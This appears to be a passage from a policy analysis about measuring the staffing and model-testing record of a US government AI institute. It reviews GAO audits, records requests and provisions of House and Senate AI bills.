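GAO has recently done part of this for another AI office. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that an office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. A similar count at the institute would be simple and informative, especially if it could be compared with figures for January 2025.

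In August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to assess which capabilities the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost along with about a third of its staff, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nobody appears to have requested a similar review of the AI institute. Ro Khanna, a senior House Democrat, sent the commerce secretary questions that month about the institute's directors and publications, but did not ask how many testers it had lost.

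An audit can still fail if agencies do not cooperate. GAO reviewed the access that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to government data at six agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO could not establish the full extent of that access because agencies withheld records, and two of them disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

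Records requests are an even weaker source of evidence. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Staff numbers are less sensitive than testing policy, so a request for them might do better.

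Two bills would produce some of the missing information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House science committee approved in June, would require a yearly report to two congressional committees on the institute's budget, its goals, the metrics for judging its work, and any gaps in talent or personnel. But the commerce secretary would write the report, and the bill does not require it to include FTEs by role or the number of models tested. The bill also does not require the department to publish the report.

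The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts for the institute outside the usual pay rules. Their retention would be easy to track, and high turnover among them would be a serious warning sign.

Other parts of the bill would keep the testing record incomplete. The director could choose whether to publish each evaluation. Information from companies would be exempt from records requests, and the institute could release it only with their consent, so the dates when companies provided their models would probably stay secret. Transformer wrote that the bill calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and what funding it should have, but under the bill the secretary "may" conduct that study and would not have to.

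The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, would require yearly audits of outside workers, whom employee counts miss. At each agency that used contractors, consultants or fellows to carry out the act, the inspector general, an internal watchdog, would report how many there were, who paid them and what work they did.

The Senate bill would also order studies from GAO, on prize competitions and on regulations that hold back AI, but it would not require a matching audit of the institute's employees. It would allow but not require NIST's director to publish combined figures that do not identify individual companies. Those figures could include the share of major models tested.
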